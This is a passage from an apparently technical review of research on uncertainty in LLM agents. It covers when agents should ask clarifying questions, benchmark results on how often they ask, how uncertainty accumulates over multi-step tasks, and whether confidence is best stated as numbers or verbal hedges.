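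Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated household assistant that prepares meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Their agent satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. An agent trained to ask questions in this task satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. The method also did about 6 percentage points better than an agent that always asked. That advantage can't come from having more answers, so it probably comes from how the method tracks what it has learned about the user.

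It was the only method that reduced the total number of questions and corrections when users could correct wrong answers. Language models simulated the users, but human annotators agreed with their verdicts on answers in 72 of 89 cases.

Dong and colleagues compared their method with alternatives such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model's stated confidence reaches a threshold. They tuned these alternatives separately for each task and each penalty per question. Their own method needed no tuning and matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one series with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was ahead at the three lowest penalties but behind at the two highest. At the highest penalty, never asking was the best policy and earned 0 points, while their method earned −0.96.

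If the model's beliefs were accurate, this method would do at least as well on average as never asking, because it asks only when the expected benefit outweighs the downside of asking. The loss suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' beliefs were reasonably calibrated for guessing animals but less so for medical diagnosis, where mistakes matter more.

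Both methods also look only one question ahead, so they can assign no value to useful steps. Recall the town with two museums, exactly one of which is open. The agent can ask which museum the user means and look up which one is open. Either step alone leaves the probability that the user's museum is open at one half, so its calculated value is zero, even though the two together would make the agent certain. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation has this limitation. A rule that matched each source of uncertainty to an action would do better here, because it would prescribe a question for the unclear request and a search for the missing fact.

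### Could a model simply learn to ask?

One could object that this calculation is unnecessary, since models can imitate the many clarifying questions in records of conversations. Training does help. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models guided only by a prompt either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with two rewards. One depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model gives to the correct answer, and the other depends on whether the model asked when the request was ambiguous. The trained model did better than the strongest alternative on three benchmarks.

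Imitating recorded conversations is a weaker form of training than this. A recording contains the reply to the question somebody asked, but not the replies to other questions or the result of acting without asking, so it can't show directly whether the question was worth asking. A model that copies the recording may copy unnecessary questions. Li, Wu and Meng could reward useful questions because they knew the correct answers and which requests were ambiguous.

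The skill may also fail to carry over to new tasks. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained language models to copy a program that always asked the question with the highest expected information gain, so the examples were better than ordinary conversations. When the researchers left one task out of training, the models didn't transfer the skill to it. The paper contrasts this with earlier work by Qiu and colleagues, whose models didn't have to choose what to ask. They learned to copy a Bayesian program's predictions and did transfer that ability to new domains.

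Simulated users give an agent more varied practice than recorded conversations do, but the agent can learn bad habits from them. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewards a model when an exchange makes it more confident of the user's true goal. If the simulated user reveals the goal in reply to any generic question, the model gets the reward without learning to ask good questions.

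For tasks that resemble the training data, learning when and what to ask is a practical alternative to calculating the value of each question. Developers still have to define that value by deciding which questions to reward and how heavily to penalise unnecessary ones.

### How often do agents ask?

Pu and colleagues measured this for five models from late 2025. They removed one or two pieces of information from tasks that agents could at least partly complete, and gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user who knew the missing details. The table shows the share of runs in which each model asked anything, and the gain in success from having the tool. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

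| Model | Tool use: runs with a question (%) | Tool use: gain (points) | Office work: runs with a question (%) | Office work: gain (points) | Coding: runs with a question (%) | Coding: gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 32 | 87 | 6.5 | 81 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 31 | 48 | 7.1 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 32 | 79 | 5.9 | 11 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63 | 26 | 18 | 4.8 | 12 | 4 |
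| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 21 | 32 | 4.2 | 0 | −1 |

Some models asked far more than others without benefiting more. In tool use, GPT-5.2 asked about 1.7 questions per run and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 0.8, yet both gained 32 points. In coding, however, persistent asking helped GPT-5.2 raise its success rate from 69 to 91 per cent, while the other models, which seldom asked, ended between 72 and 79 per cent. Whether GPT-5.2 asked too much there depends on the penalty for each question, and this test applied none.

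The questions were often poor. A language model reviewed the runs and found that the most common fault was packing several questions into one. Of the runs in which each agent asked anything, the reviewing model labelled GPT-5.2 as asking unnecessarily in 38 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash as asking too little in 31 per cent.

Agents ask fewer questions when told in the prompt that the user is busy. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was in a live session waiting for its questions or that the user was a busy executive. The number of questions was 266 over 300 runs in the first condition and 124 in the second. The gain in the share of subgoals completed fell proportionally less, from 25.6 to 16.7 points, so the questions the agent dropped were on average less useful than those it kept.

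Agents asked much less often in a later test. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 48 tasks. It combined each model with each of four harnesses, the software that supplies a model's context and runs its tools. On unclear requests, agents asked for clarification in an average of 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of runs with three of the harnesses and 26.6 per cent with the fourth. The choice of harness affected this rate more than the choice of model did, so how often an agent asks isn't simply a property of its model. Pu and colleagues had given their agents a dedicated tool for asking, which may partly explain why those agents asked more.

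The agents in this test received no replies when they asked for clarification. To estimate how the agents would have done with replies, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked with that agent's average result on the complete version of the task. Success requires completing the task and following its rules.

| Request | Completed (%) | Successful (%) | Successful with replies, estimated (%) |
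|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Rules missing | 77.5 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

A missing goal did more damage than an ambiguous one, but the ambiguous goal would have done more if the agent had received replies. An agent has more reason to ask about an obvious gap than about a vague phrase it can interpret somehow. Pu and colleagues noticed the same thing when they replaced details with phrases like "the file" and agents often made confident but wrong assumptions.

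Agents asked least when the request omitted a rule. They completed as many tasks as usual but broke an unstated rule in every one they completed. The estimated gain of 3.2 points implies that they asked in only about 4 per cent of these runs, if these runs were otherwise typical. The scoring partly explains why no completed task was free of violations, since no agent can ask about every rule that might exist. But some of the forbidden actions involved access to protected information, and a careful agent might have checked before taking them. An uncertainty score helps little in these cases, because nothing in the task makes the agent doubt that it may proceed.

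Other tests also mostly find that models ask too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises two benchmarks, one on dialogue and one on tool use. In the first, ten models asked too little, especially as conversations grew longer. In the second, agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking. *Knowing but Not Showing* reports that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it, even though its scoring counts a response as asking when it contains a question but also gives an answer.

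More reasoning doesn't seem to help models ask for clarification. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), reasoning models could write better code from complete requirements, but their questions about ambiguous requirements were not substantially better. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low. They suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to check whether it has understood the request.

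Most of these tests assume the user has the missing information, either because a simulator holds the full task description or because the estimate substitutes results from complete requests. Real users sometimes won't know the answer, as in the second row of the film table, where the value of asking fell from 0.4 to 0.1. The measured gains are therefore probably higher than agents would achieve in practice.

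### Do separate scores lead to more completed tasks?

An agent can't always decide whether to ask from a single risk score. Lin and colleagues point out that two situations can have the same risk of failure even though a quick question would prevent failure in one and nothing would prevent it in the other. This is a reason to use at least two scores, an idea that Matsnev (2026) tested directly in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*.

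In Matsnev's method, the model writes two numbers at every step. Action confidence is how sure it is that its next action will advance the task. Request uncertainty runs from 0, if the request is fully specified, to 1, if critical details are missing. The agent must ask for clarification when request uncertainty reaches 0.5. The method changes only the prompt, so it works with commercial models whose internal probabilities are hidden.

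Matsnev compared it with two methods that use a single confidence score. One keeps the agent's earlier scores in its history, and the other discards them. Five models, including GPT-5.1, performed about 100 tasks with each method in a simulated online shop and another 100 in a simulated household. Half of the tasks lacked details, such as the colour of a product or the object to be moved. If an agent asked about one of these tasks, it received the complete request without penalty.

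The main measure was F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the agent's clarification requests that were justified with the share of unclear tasks in which it asked. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Method | Shop: F1 | Shop: tasks completed (%) | Household: F1 | Household: tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, forgotten | 0.18 | 10.0 | 0.39 | 41.2 |
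| One score, remembered | 0.21 | 7.9 | 0.50 | 41.1 |
| Two scores | 0.46 | 10.3 | 0.68 | 37.3 |

The two-score method had the highest F1 for every model in the shop and for four of the five in the household. In the household, its average F1 was 73 per cent higher than that of the method that discards its scores and 36 per cent higher than that of the method that keeps them.

These gains look less impressive beside an agent that asks about every task. Its questions would be justified half the time and it would never miss an unclear request, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The two-score method barely exceeds this in the household and falls well short of it in the shop. It decided correctly whether to ask in 68 per cent of household tasks and 49 per cent of shop tasks, where random guessing would average 50 per cent. The result also depends on the threshold, since raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 lowered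 the average F1 to 0.50 in the household and 0.29 in the shop.

The prompts for all three methods included an instruction to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous. The two-score prompt also included instructions to "be meticulous" and to consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option. Some of the increase in F1 may come from this stronger encouragement to ask rather than from the second score.

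Better detection of unclear requests didn't lead to more completed tasks overall. Across these two benchmarks and three standard ones without added ambiguity, average success was 28.6 per cent for the method that discards its score, 27.8 per cent for the one that keeps it and 27.0 per cent for the two-score method. Matsnev attributes the decline to "capability dilution", meaning that the model uses part of its limited reasoning to assess its uncertainty. In runs where only the two-score method failed, the agent often discussed at length whether the request was clear and then gave little thought to its action. The explanation is plausible, but with about 100 tasks per combination, the overall difference of 1.6 points could also be due to chance.

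The averages hide large differences between models. In the household, DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate fell from 54.0 per cent with one forgotten score to 22.9 per cent with two scores, while that of the other four models together rose from 38.0 to 40.9 per cent. Separate scores may therefore help some models, but this experiment doesn't show that they improve final success in general, even though questions carried no penalty and the user always knew the answer. The studies by Pu and colleagues and by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that well-chosen questions can improve success, but they don't compare separate uncertainty scores with a single one. A fairer test would encourage every method equally to ask questions and would penalise each question.

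## How does uncertainty build up over a long task?

An agent that succeeds at 99 per cent of its steps can still fail most long tasks. If its steps are independent, it gets through 10 steps without an error 90 per cent of the time, 50 steps 61 per cent of the time and 100 steps 37 per cent of the time. A confidence score for one answer does not measure this decline. Lin and colleagues add that an agent builds each step on its own earlier output, so an early mistake can spoil later steps that look reasonable on their own. Tools and users also supply part of the text, and often nobody can tell whether a step was right until the task ends.

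### A formula for the whole task

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, describe a task as a series of turns. In each turn the agent takes an action, such as a message or a tool call, and receives an observation, such as the user's reply or the tool's result. An environment state holds the conversation so far, which the agent can read, and any databases, which it can see only through tools. Because entropies add up along a sequence, the total is

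**total uncertainty = uncertainty of the request + sum over turns of (uncertainty of the action + uncertainty of the observation)**

Each term in the total uncertainty is conditional on what has already happened. With a single turn and no observation, only the terms for the question and the answer remain, and most existing methods estimate only the answer's term. Oh and colleagues want successful runs to have lower total uncertainty, on average, than failed ones.

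An agent with higher total entropy isn't necessarily more likely to be wrong. Suppose the users who ask the Harry Potter question are evenly split between Britain and Japan, and each knows which country's date they want. One agent always asks for the country and then gives the right date. Its actions are predictable, but the user's reply has an entropy of 1 bit, which adds 1 bit to the total. Another agent always gives the British date and stops, which adds 0 bits, but it is right only half the time.

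Oh and colleagues recognise that in most methods every step adds uncertainty, even one that gathers information. They sketch an alternative that subtracts the information gained from any action that seeks information and is supported by the evidence so far. They measure this gain as the mutual information between the new observation and the user's initial request. In the film example, though, the agent already knows the words of the request and needs information about what they mean.

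### Four challenges

Oh and colleagues illustrate the practical difficulties with τ²-bench, a test in which agents use tools to serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. The first challenge is choosing an uncertainty estimator. Token probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models, repeating a long task many times is expensive, and a model's stated confidence has little theoretical basis. The table shows how well three scores, averaged over each run, predicted success or failure.

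| Model and domain | Tasks completed (%) | AUROC: token probability | AUROC: token entropy | AUROC: stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Most of these values are close to chance. The last row is also based on only about four failures, since the telecom domain has 114 tasks.

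Uncertainty about what users and tools will say is another challenge. An agent's own model can assign probabilities to a customer's messages, but these differed markedly from those of the model playing the customer. The gap would probably be even larger with a real customer.

The third challenge is to track how uncertainty rises and falls during a task. Average action uncertainty didn't clearly separate failed runs from successful ones, and in the telecom domain it fell more sharply towards the end of the failed runs. The last challenge is a shortage of data for checking uncertainty estimates. Only four of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed evaluate every turn.

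### Five sources or two?

Lin and colleagues sort an agent's uncertainty into five sources and match each with a response.

| Source | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | An instruction with several valid readings | Ask the user |
| Epistemic | A missing or outdated fact | Search, or hand over the task |
| Tool or environment | An unreliable tool or conflicting search results | Check, or call the tool again |
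| Accumulated | An early misreading that affects later steps | Replan or go back |
| Inter-agent | Several agents that agree because they share an error | Weigh their claims and keep dissenting views |

They argue that the last three don't fit cleanly into the classical split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Their main example is a flaky tool. Its noise looks aleatoric at any one step, but the agent can sometimes reduce its uncertainty by calling the tool again.

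Suppose a tool reports whether a product is in stock and is right 80 per cent of the time. The agent starts with even odds that the product is in stock. The table shows its expected uncertainty in two cases. In the first, each call has an independent 20 per cent chance of being wrong. In the second, every call reads the same record, which has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong.

| Calls | Independent errors (bits) | Same record every time (bits) |
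|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.72 |

If the tool's errors are independent, repeated calls reveal whether the product is in stock, so the agent's uncertainty about the stock is epistemic. The noise in each report is aleatoric, because what the next call returns is partly chance. Even an agent that knew the product was in stock would have 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the next report, however often it had called before. The boundary between the two kinds looks blurred only if "the tool's uncertainty" refers to both.

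If the tool reads the same record every time, calling it again is useless, but a call to the warehouse might resolve the uncertainty. This is Young's distinction between more data of the same kind and data from a different source. The agent may also not know whether the tool reads one fixed record or gives independent reports. Two conflicting reports would rule out a single fixed record, but two matching reports are much weaker evidence for one, because independent reports also agree 68 per cent of the time.

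The same arithmetic covers agents that consult each other. If three agents work independently and are each right 80 per cent of the time, a unanimous answer has a 98.5 per cent probability of being right, given even odds at the start. If two of them copy the third, their shared answer is right 80 per cent of the time. Lin and colleagues describe a method that estimates whether an agent would have voted differently without its neighbours' messages, and gives less weight to votes that would have changed. This addresses the problem of counting the same evidence more than once, but the agents are still uncertain about an ordinary unknown fact.

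Accumulated uncertainty likewise describes how a problem spreads. An agent that misreads which file the user wants may edit, test and submit the wrong one, so one mistaken belief causes three failures. Lin and colleagues largely accept this in an appendix, where they write that tool uncertainty is epistemic if the agent doesn't know how reliable the tool is and aleatoric if the tool is inherently noisy, and that accumulation isn't a further type. They keep the five labels because each calls for a different response, which is a good reason for a developer to use them but doesn't make the last three new kinds of uncertainty.

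### Why calibrated steps can give a wrong total

An agent can be perfectly calibrated at every step and still misjudge its chance of completing the task. In an example from Lin and colleagues, each of a task's two steps succeeds half the time. The agent always states 50 per cent confidence, so it is calibrated at each step. Multiplying the two confidences gives an estimate of 25 per cent for the whole task.

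| What decides the steps | Product of the confidences | Actual chance that both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| A separate coin for each step | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One coin, and both steps need heads | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| One coin, and the steps need opposite faces | 0.25 | 0 |

For two steps with success probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation *ρ* between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

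Here the square root is 0.25, so correlations of 0, 1 and −1 give the three results in the table. Multiplication works if the agent uses the chance that the second step succeeds *given that the first did*. That chance is 1 when both steps need heads and 0 when they need opposite faces.

Calibration over the whole trajectory is a separate requirement. If an agent states a 70 per cent chance of final success at any point in the task, 70 per cent of such runs should succeed. Lin and colleagues note that the coin example depends on judging each step by its own local goal. One could instead count a step as successful only if the task can still succeed afterwards. When the steps need opposite faces, the first step would always count as a failure, and 50 per cent confidence in it would be wrong. But to apply that rule during a task, the agent would have to know how the task could end, which is what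 it is trying to estimate.

The table is the same whether someone has already tossed the coin or will toss it during the first step, so multiplication fails for either type of uncertainty. But the type does affect what the agent can do. If the coin is already lying under a cup, the agent may be able to look before it starts.

Two errors affect the product of the step confidences. Overconfidence at each step makes it too high, and treating steps as independent when they tend to succeed or fail together makes it too low. Lin and colleagues measured both errors with chains of four unrelated questions. A model completed a chain only if it answered all four correctly. On mathematics problems answered in one conversation, the model's stated confidences multiplied to 0.84 on average. Its accuracies multiplied to 0.37, and it completed 42 per cent of the chains. Overconfidence therefore raised the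 estimate by 0.47, while ignoring the link between steps lowered it by only 0.05.

The link was stronger in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which each action changes what the agent sees next. Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it didn't lengthen an expert program's route to the goal. For one model, multiplying the accuracies of 20 steps gave 0.49, but the measured chance of 20 steps without an error was 0.62.

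### Four models and up to 50 steps

Lin and colleagues also asked four models at every step how likely they were to eventually succeed. Two answered 300 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several documents, with a limit of six steps per question. The other two worked in ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps. The table shows the average stated probability of success minus the actual success rate, so a positive number means overconfidence.

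| Model and task | Tasks completed (%) | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7 | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7 | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 31.7 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four models were overconfident late in their runs, although the figure for Gemini comes from only 13 late steps. This is partly because successful runs tend to finish early, so a run still going at step 45 will probably fail, and the models didn't lower their estimates enough to reflect this. In ALFWorld, a simple formula that used only the step number predicted success with an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama. The models' own estimates scored 0.53 and 0.29, so Llama was on average more confident in the runs that failed. On HotpotQA, where most runs were short, the step number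 predicted success poorly, and Gemini's estimates ranked its runs better.

A single calibration figure can hide this drift. When Lin and colleagues corrected Qwen2.5-32B's estimates with one adjustment for all steps, its overall calibration error fell from 0.125 to 0.028, but its overconfidence at the sixth step rose from 0.32 to 0.41.

Warnings would also need to come early. In ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first error came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama. Both models' average confidence in the mistaken action was about 85 per cent. In roughly six out of ten of these runs, the agent later recovered, meaning that the remaining route became as short as it had been before the error. Yet no more than one in ten succeeded, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps used in recovering.

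### Which single-answer methods carry over?

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared the main types of single-answer score on complete agent runs. It tested five models on the three τ²-bench domains and on 200 tool-use tasks from another benchmark, BFCL-v4. Some scores used token probabilities, and others came from asking the model to assess its own transcript. The rest measured how similar the original run was to three repeats of the same task. The table gives the AUROC of the best score of each type, averaged over the combinations of model and dataset.

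| Type of score | Average of the best AUROCs | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| The model's assessment of its own run | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Agreement between final messages | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Agreement between the types of action taken | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Agreement on the outcome, judged by another model | 0.69 | 0.87 |

These averages favour types with many variants, because Bouchard and Chauhan picked the best variant after seeing the results. Token probabilities had the most variants and still did poorly. Their performance also depended heavily on how the turns were combined. For Qwen3.5-9B in the telecom domain, one token-probability score had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over all turns and 0.23 when taken from the first turn alone. Self-assessment, which needs only one more reading of the transcript, was the best of the methods that use little compute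 in most settings, but it too fell below chance for some models in the airline domain.

Agreement between repeated runs was often the strongest signal, but it can't distinguish a reliable agent from one that fails the same way every time. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed only 11 per cent, and the judged-agreement score had an AUROC of 0.34. Repeated runs also mix several sources of uncertainty, because the simulated customer's replies can change along with the agent's actions. When Bouchard and Chauhan kept the airline conversations fixed and repeated only the agent's next action, the AUROC was at most 0.59. Much of the signal may therefore come from how a run unfolds. With 50 to 200 tasks per dataset, small differences between scores could be due to chance.

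Other methods try to model how uncertainty passes from step to step. In *From Sequence to Structure*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) represent a run as a network that links each step to the earlier ones it depends on, for example because it repeats an action or responds to an error message. A step's risk combines its own uncertainty with the risk of the steps linked to it. For three models tested on τ²-bench and two other benchmarks, this method had average AUROCs of 0.66, 0.65 and 0.78, compared with 0.61, 0.63 and 0.76 for the best earlier method. The gains are consistent but small. Ma and colleagues also report that the riskiest steps of failed runs occur throughout the run, but they identified those steps with their own risk score, so this isn't independent evidence of where the errors began.

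### Do the two kinds accumulate differently?

These experiments all tested whether a single number predicts success, and none tested separate aleatoric and epistemic scores. The low AUROCs and late overconfidence are therefore evidence about how well uncertainty is estimated, and would be just as troubling if researchers stopped using the two terms.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty affects how uncertainty adds up. Suppose an agent predicts repeated tosses of a coin that favours one side nine to one. The agent doesn't know which side, but it sees each result before the next toss.

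| Tosses | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 1.680 | 0.938 | 0.742 |
| 50 | 24.4 | 23.4 | 1.0 |

The aleatoric part grows by the same amount with every toss. The epistemic part can never exceed 1 bit, because there is only one hidden fact with two possible values. An agent that multiplied its first epistemic score by 50 would get 26.6 bits, because it would count the same uncertainty 50 times. Lin and colleagues describe a method, UProp, that avoids this by measuring how much uncertainty each decision adds, given everything that came before. In a real task, new unknowns can appear at any step, so the epistemic part may keep growing, but an unknown that affects many steps should be counted only once.

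Oh and colleagues describe another problem, which concerns the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. When an agent is unsure what to do next, it may lack knowledge, or several actions may be equally good. As with questions that have several right answers, the uncertainty at that step can't show which. In a simulator, however, a developer can restart the task from that point and complete it several times after each possible action. The agent's uncertainty is harmless if every action leads to success equally often, but if only one action leads to success, the agent is missing something it could learn. Lin and colleagues report that researchers already use such reruns to label the steps of mathematical reasoning. A live agent that sends emails or deletes files can't try each option.

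## Should an agent state its uncertainty in numbers or in words?

An agent may still be unsure of the answer after asking questions and searching, and it then has to report its uncertainty in a form the recipient can use. Suppose an agent knows that the first Harry Potter film premiered in London before its cinema release, and estimates that six in ten people who ask when it came out mean the cinema release. It could answer in three ways.

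| Form | Answer |
|---|---|
| Percentage | 16 November 2001 (60 per cent) |
| Hedge | It was probably 16 November 2001. |
| Explanation | The film opened in cinemas on 16 November 2001, but it premiered in London on 4 November. Your question could mean either, so tell me which one you need. |

A second agent might remember both dates but not which was the cinema release. Its user should look the date up, while the first agent's user only has to say what they meant. Both agents could still give the same percentage and the same hedge, and differ only in how they explain their uncertainty.

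An explanation of this kind has the three parts that Kirchhof and colleagues recommend for human readers: the competing answers, the reason for the doubt and what would resolve it. They compare the list of answers to the prediction sets that statisticians use, which should be as small as possible while still covering every likely answer. They also worry that people blindly trust an answer once the number beside it is high enough. They base this worry on testimony from users in an earlier study, not on an experiment comparing the formats.

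Numbers are easier to use when the recipient is another program. Software that withholds answers below 80 per cent confidence can compare a number with that threshold directly, but would have to interpret a sentence first. Some systems need both formats. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) discusses agents that prescribe medicines on their own when their confidence is high and otherwise pass the case to a clinician. The number determines whether a clinician sees the case, and the clinician then needs an explanation in words of what the agent was unsure about.

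A stated percentage is less precise than it looks. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked models from two families for their confidence in fixed answers to 100 trivia questions, then reworded the request without changing its meaning. The stated confidence changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. With an acceptance threshold of 0.8, these changes reversed 4 to 9 per cent of decisions to accept or reject an answer.

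### How readers interpret the words

Readers interpret hedges less consistently than numbers, because they attach different probabilities to the same phrase. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools studies in which people translated hedges into numbers. On average, "very likely" meant 85 per cent, "quite likely" 72 per cent, "somewhat likely" 59 per cent and "not likely" 21 per cent, but individual answers varied widely. In one of the pooled studies, the middle half of the answers for "likely" ranged from 55 to 85 per cent.

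According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 per cent, with an average of 42. People also read the same phrase as a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one.

Language models also vary in how they interpret words for probability. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared their interpretations with a benchmark built from 20 studies of people, and "possible" was again the most variable expression. Most models could translate coherently between words and numbers in both directions, though a few did no better than chance. Asking for explanations made each model more consistent with itself but increased the differences between models. A hedge can therefore change meaning when one agent passes it to another built on a different model, which is another reason for programs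 to exchange numbers.

### Calibration and faithfulness

Researchers test verbal uncertainty for calibration and faithfulness. To test calibration, they compare the words with the model's accuracy, so about 85 per cent of the answers it calls "very likely" should be right. To test faithfulness, they compare the words with how much the model's own answers vary, which doesn't require knowing the right answers.

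Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, use a faithfulness score that Gal Yona and co-authors introduced in 2024. The model answers the same question many times. Its confidence in a claim, C, is the share of those answers that don't contradict the claim. The decisiveness of the wording, D, is the probability that readers would attach to it. For a response with one claim, the score is

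faithfulness = 1 − |D − C|

and for longer responses the gap is averaged over the claims. The table applies this to the capital of Australia, taking "certain" as 1 and "likely" as 0.6.

| Answers when asked ten times | Statement to the user | C | D | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney ten times | It is certain that it's Sydney. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Canberra six times, other cities four times | It is certain that it's Canberra. | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
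| Canberra six times, other cities four times | It is likely that it's Canberra. | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

The first statement is perfectly faithful and wrong. The second is right, but it hides the model's doubt.

To score a model on a whole dataset, researchers sort its responses into ten confidence bands and weight each band equally. Otherwise, a model that rarely varies its answers could score well by always sounding certain. With equal weights, a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, which Eikema and colleagues treat as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. But a model that expressed every claim with a decisiveness of 0.5 would score about 0.75, even though its wording would be just as uninformative. A score in the 0.7s therefore isn't enough to show that a model's hedges vary with its confidence.

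Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that faithfulness is a more achievable aim than eliminating errors. They simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25 per cent of the time and whose confidence separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its error rate to 5 per cent by withholding answers would mean discarding 52 per cent of its correct answers. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in the literature for realistic factual questions, it would discard about 28 per cent. They prefer that the model give uncertain answers with a suitable hedge. A model could in principle do this without identifying which answers are true, because faithfulness only requires the hedge to match the model's own probabilities.

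Matching a model's stated confidence to the agreement between its samples doesn't help with errors that the model makes consistently. In the test by Meyer and colleagues, three further samples all agreed with the wrong answer for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight, so a faithful statement would have sounded certain. The models' stated confidence predicted correctness better than agreement between samples did, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 compared with 0.77 and 0.79. Training a model to state its agreement rate could therefore replace a better signal with a worse one, although 17 errors are too few to settle this.

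### Do hedges follow a model's confidence?

If a model uses "perhaps" differently from people but consistently, its users could still learn what it means by the word. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 datasets. They measured a model's confidence by the agreement between its repeated answers, and averaged it over the sentences containing each hedge. They then checked how well each average predicted the model's confidence in other sentences with the same hedge.

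For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on other datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but these were easy to achieve because its hedges differed so little in average confidence. Most models' hedges ranked in a similar order across datasets, largely because sentences without a hedge ranked consistently. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A user who learned what a model's "perhaps" means on one kind of task couldn't safely rely on that meaning elsewhere.

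*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that the percentages models stated predicted whether they would later stand by an answer or abstain substantially better than whether the answer was right. This was true of four ordinary models and four reasoning models. Calibrated token probabilities were more closely tied to correctness. A stated percentage may therefore reflect how ready the model is to commit to its answer, which is useful for predicting its behaviour but is not what the user wants to know.

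Models often seem to contain information about their uncertainty that their text doesn't report faithfully. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reaches this conclusion after summarising several studies of models' activations. If so, training could make a model's stated uncertainty more accurate without teaching it any new facts.

### Training a model to report its doubts

Eikema and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on the models' own answers, with hedges added. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions, calculated the confidence in each answer, and had another language model add the matching hedge, such as "very likely" for a confidence of 0.85.

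| Method | Faithfulness on PopQA, three models |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.52–0.53 |
| Prompt asking for hedges | 0.55–0.59 |
| Trained, hedge in a separate sentence at the end | 0.59–0.73 |
| Trained, hedge woven into the answer | 0.71–0.79 |

The improvement carried over to two other question sets, and the tested model's accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. A model that gave every claim a decisiveness of 0.5 could match some of these scores, but in the published examples the trained model's hedges range from "unlikely" to "certain".

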